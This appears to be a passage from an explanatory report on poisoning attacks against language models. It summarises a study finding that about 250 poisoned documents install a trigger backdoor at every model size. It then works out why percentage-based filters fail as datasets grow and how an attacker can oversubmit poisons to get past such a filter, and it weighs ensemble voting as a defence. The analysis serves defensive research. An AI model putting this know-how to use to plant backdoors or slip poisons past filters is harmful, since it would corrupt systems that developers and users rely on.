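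Language models can be vulnerable to even smaller shares of poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more training text but fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. Each poisoned document was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

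Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples. They tested only simple behaviours. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and they did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through.

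If an attack's success depends on the number of poisons and not on their share of the data, a filter tuned to a percentage gets steadily worse as datasets grow. If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set has about 155 million documents. Spectral signatures, set for at most 1% poison, would discard 2.3 million of them to catch at most 250. Setting the limit to 250 documents would avoid discarding so many clean ones, but the poisons would have to rank almost at the top. Under the condition Tran and colleagues derived, the poisons' average would have to lie nearly 2,000 times $\sigma$ from that of the clean documents to guarantee success, compared with 24.5 times for a share of 1%.

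An attacker can also easily get past a filter that misses a fixed share of poisons by submitting more of them. If 250 documents must survive and the filter catches 96%, the attacker can submit 6,250, which is only 0.004% of the largest training set.

Voting may work better against this kind of attack. Splitting the same training set among 20 models would give each about 13 billion tokens (words or word fragments), which is within the range that Souly and colleagues tested. Each would get only 12 or 13 of the 250 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. An attacker who couldn't choose where the documents went would need roughly 5,000 to control most of the votes. But each model would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and the defender would have to run all 20 for every answer.
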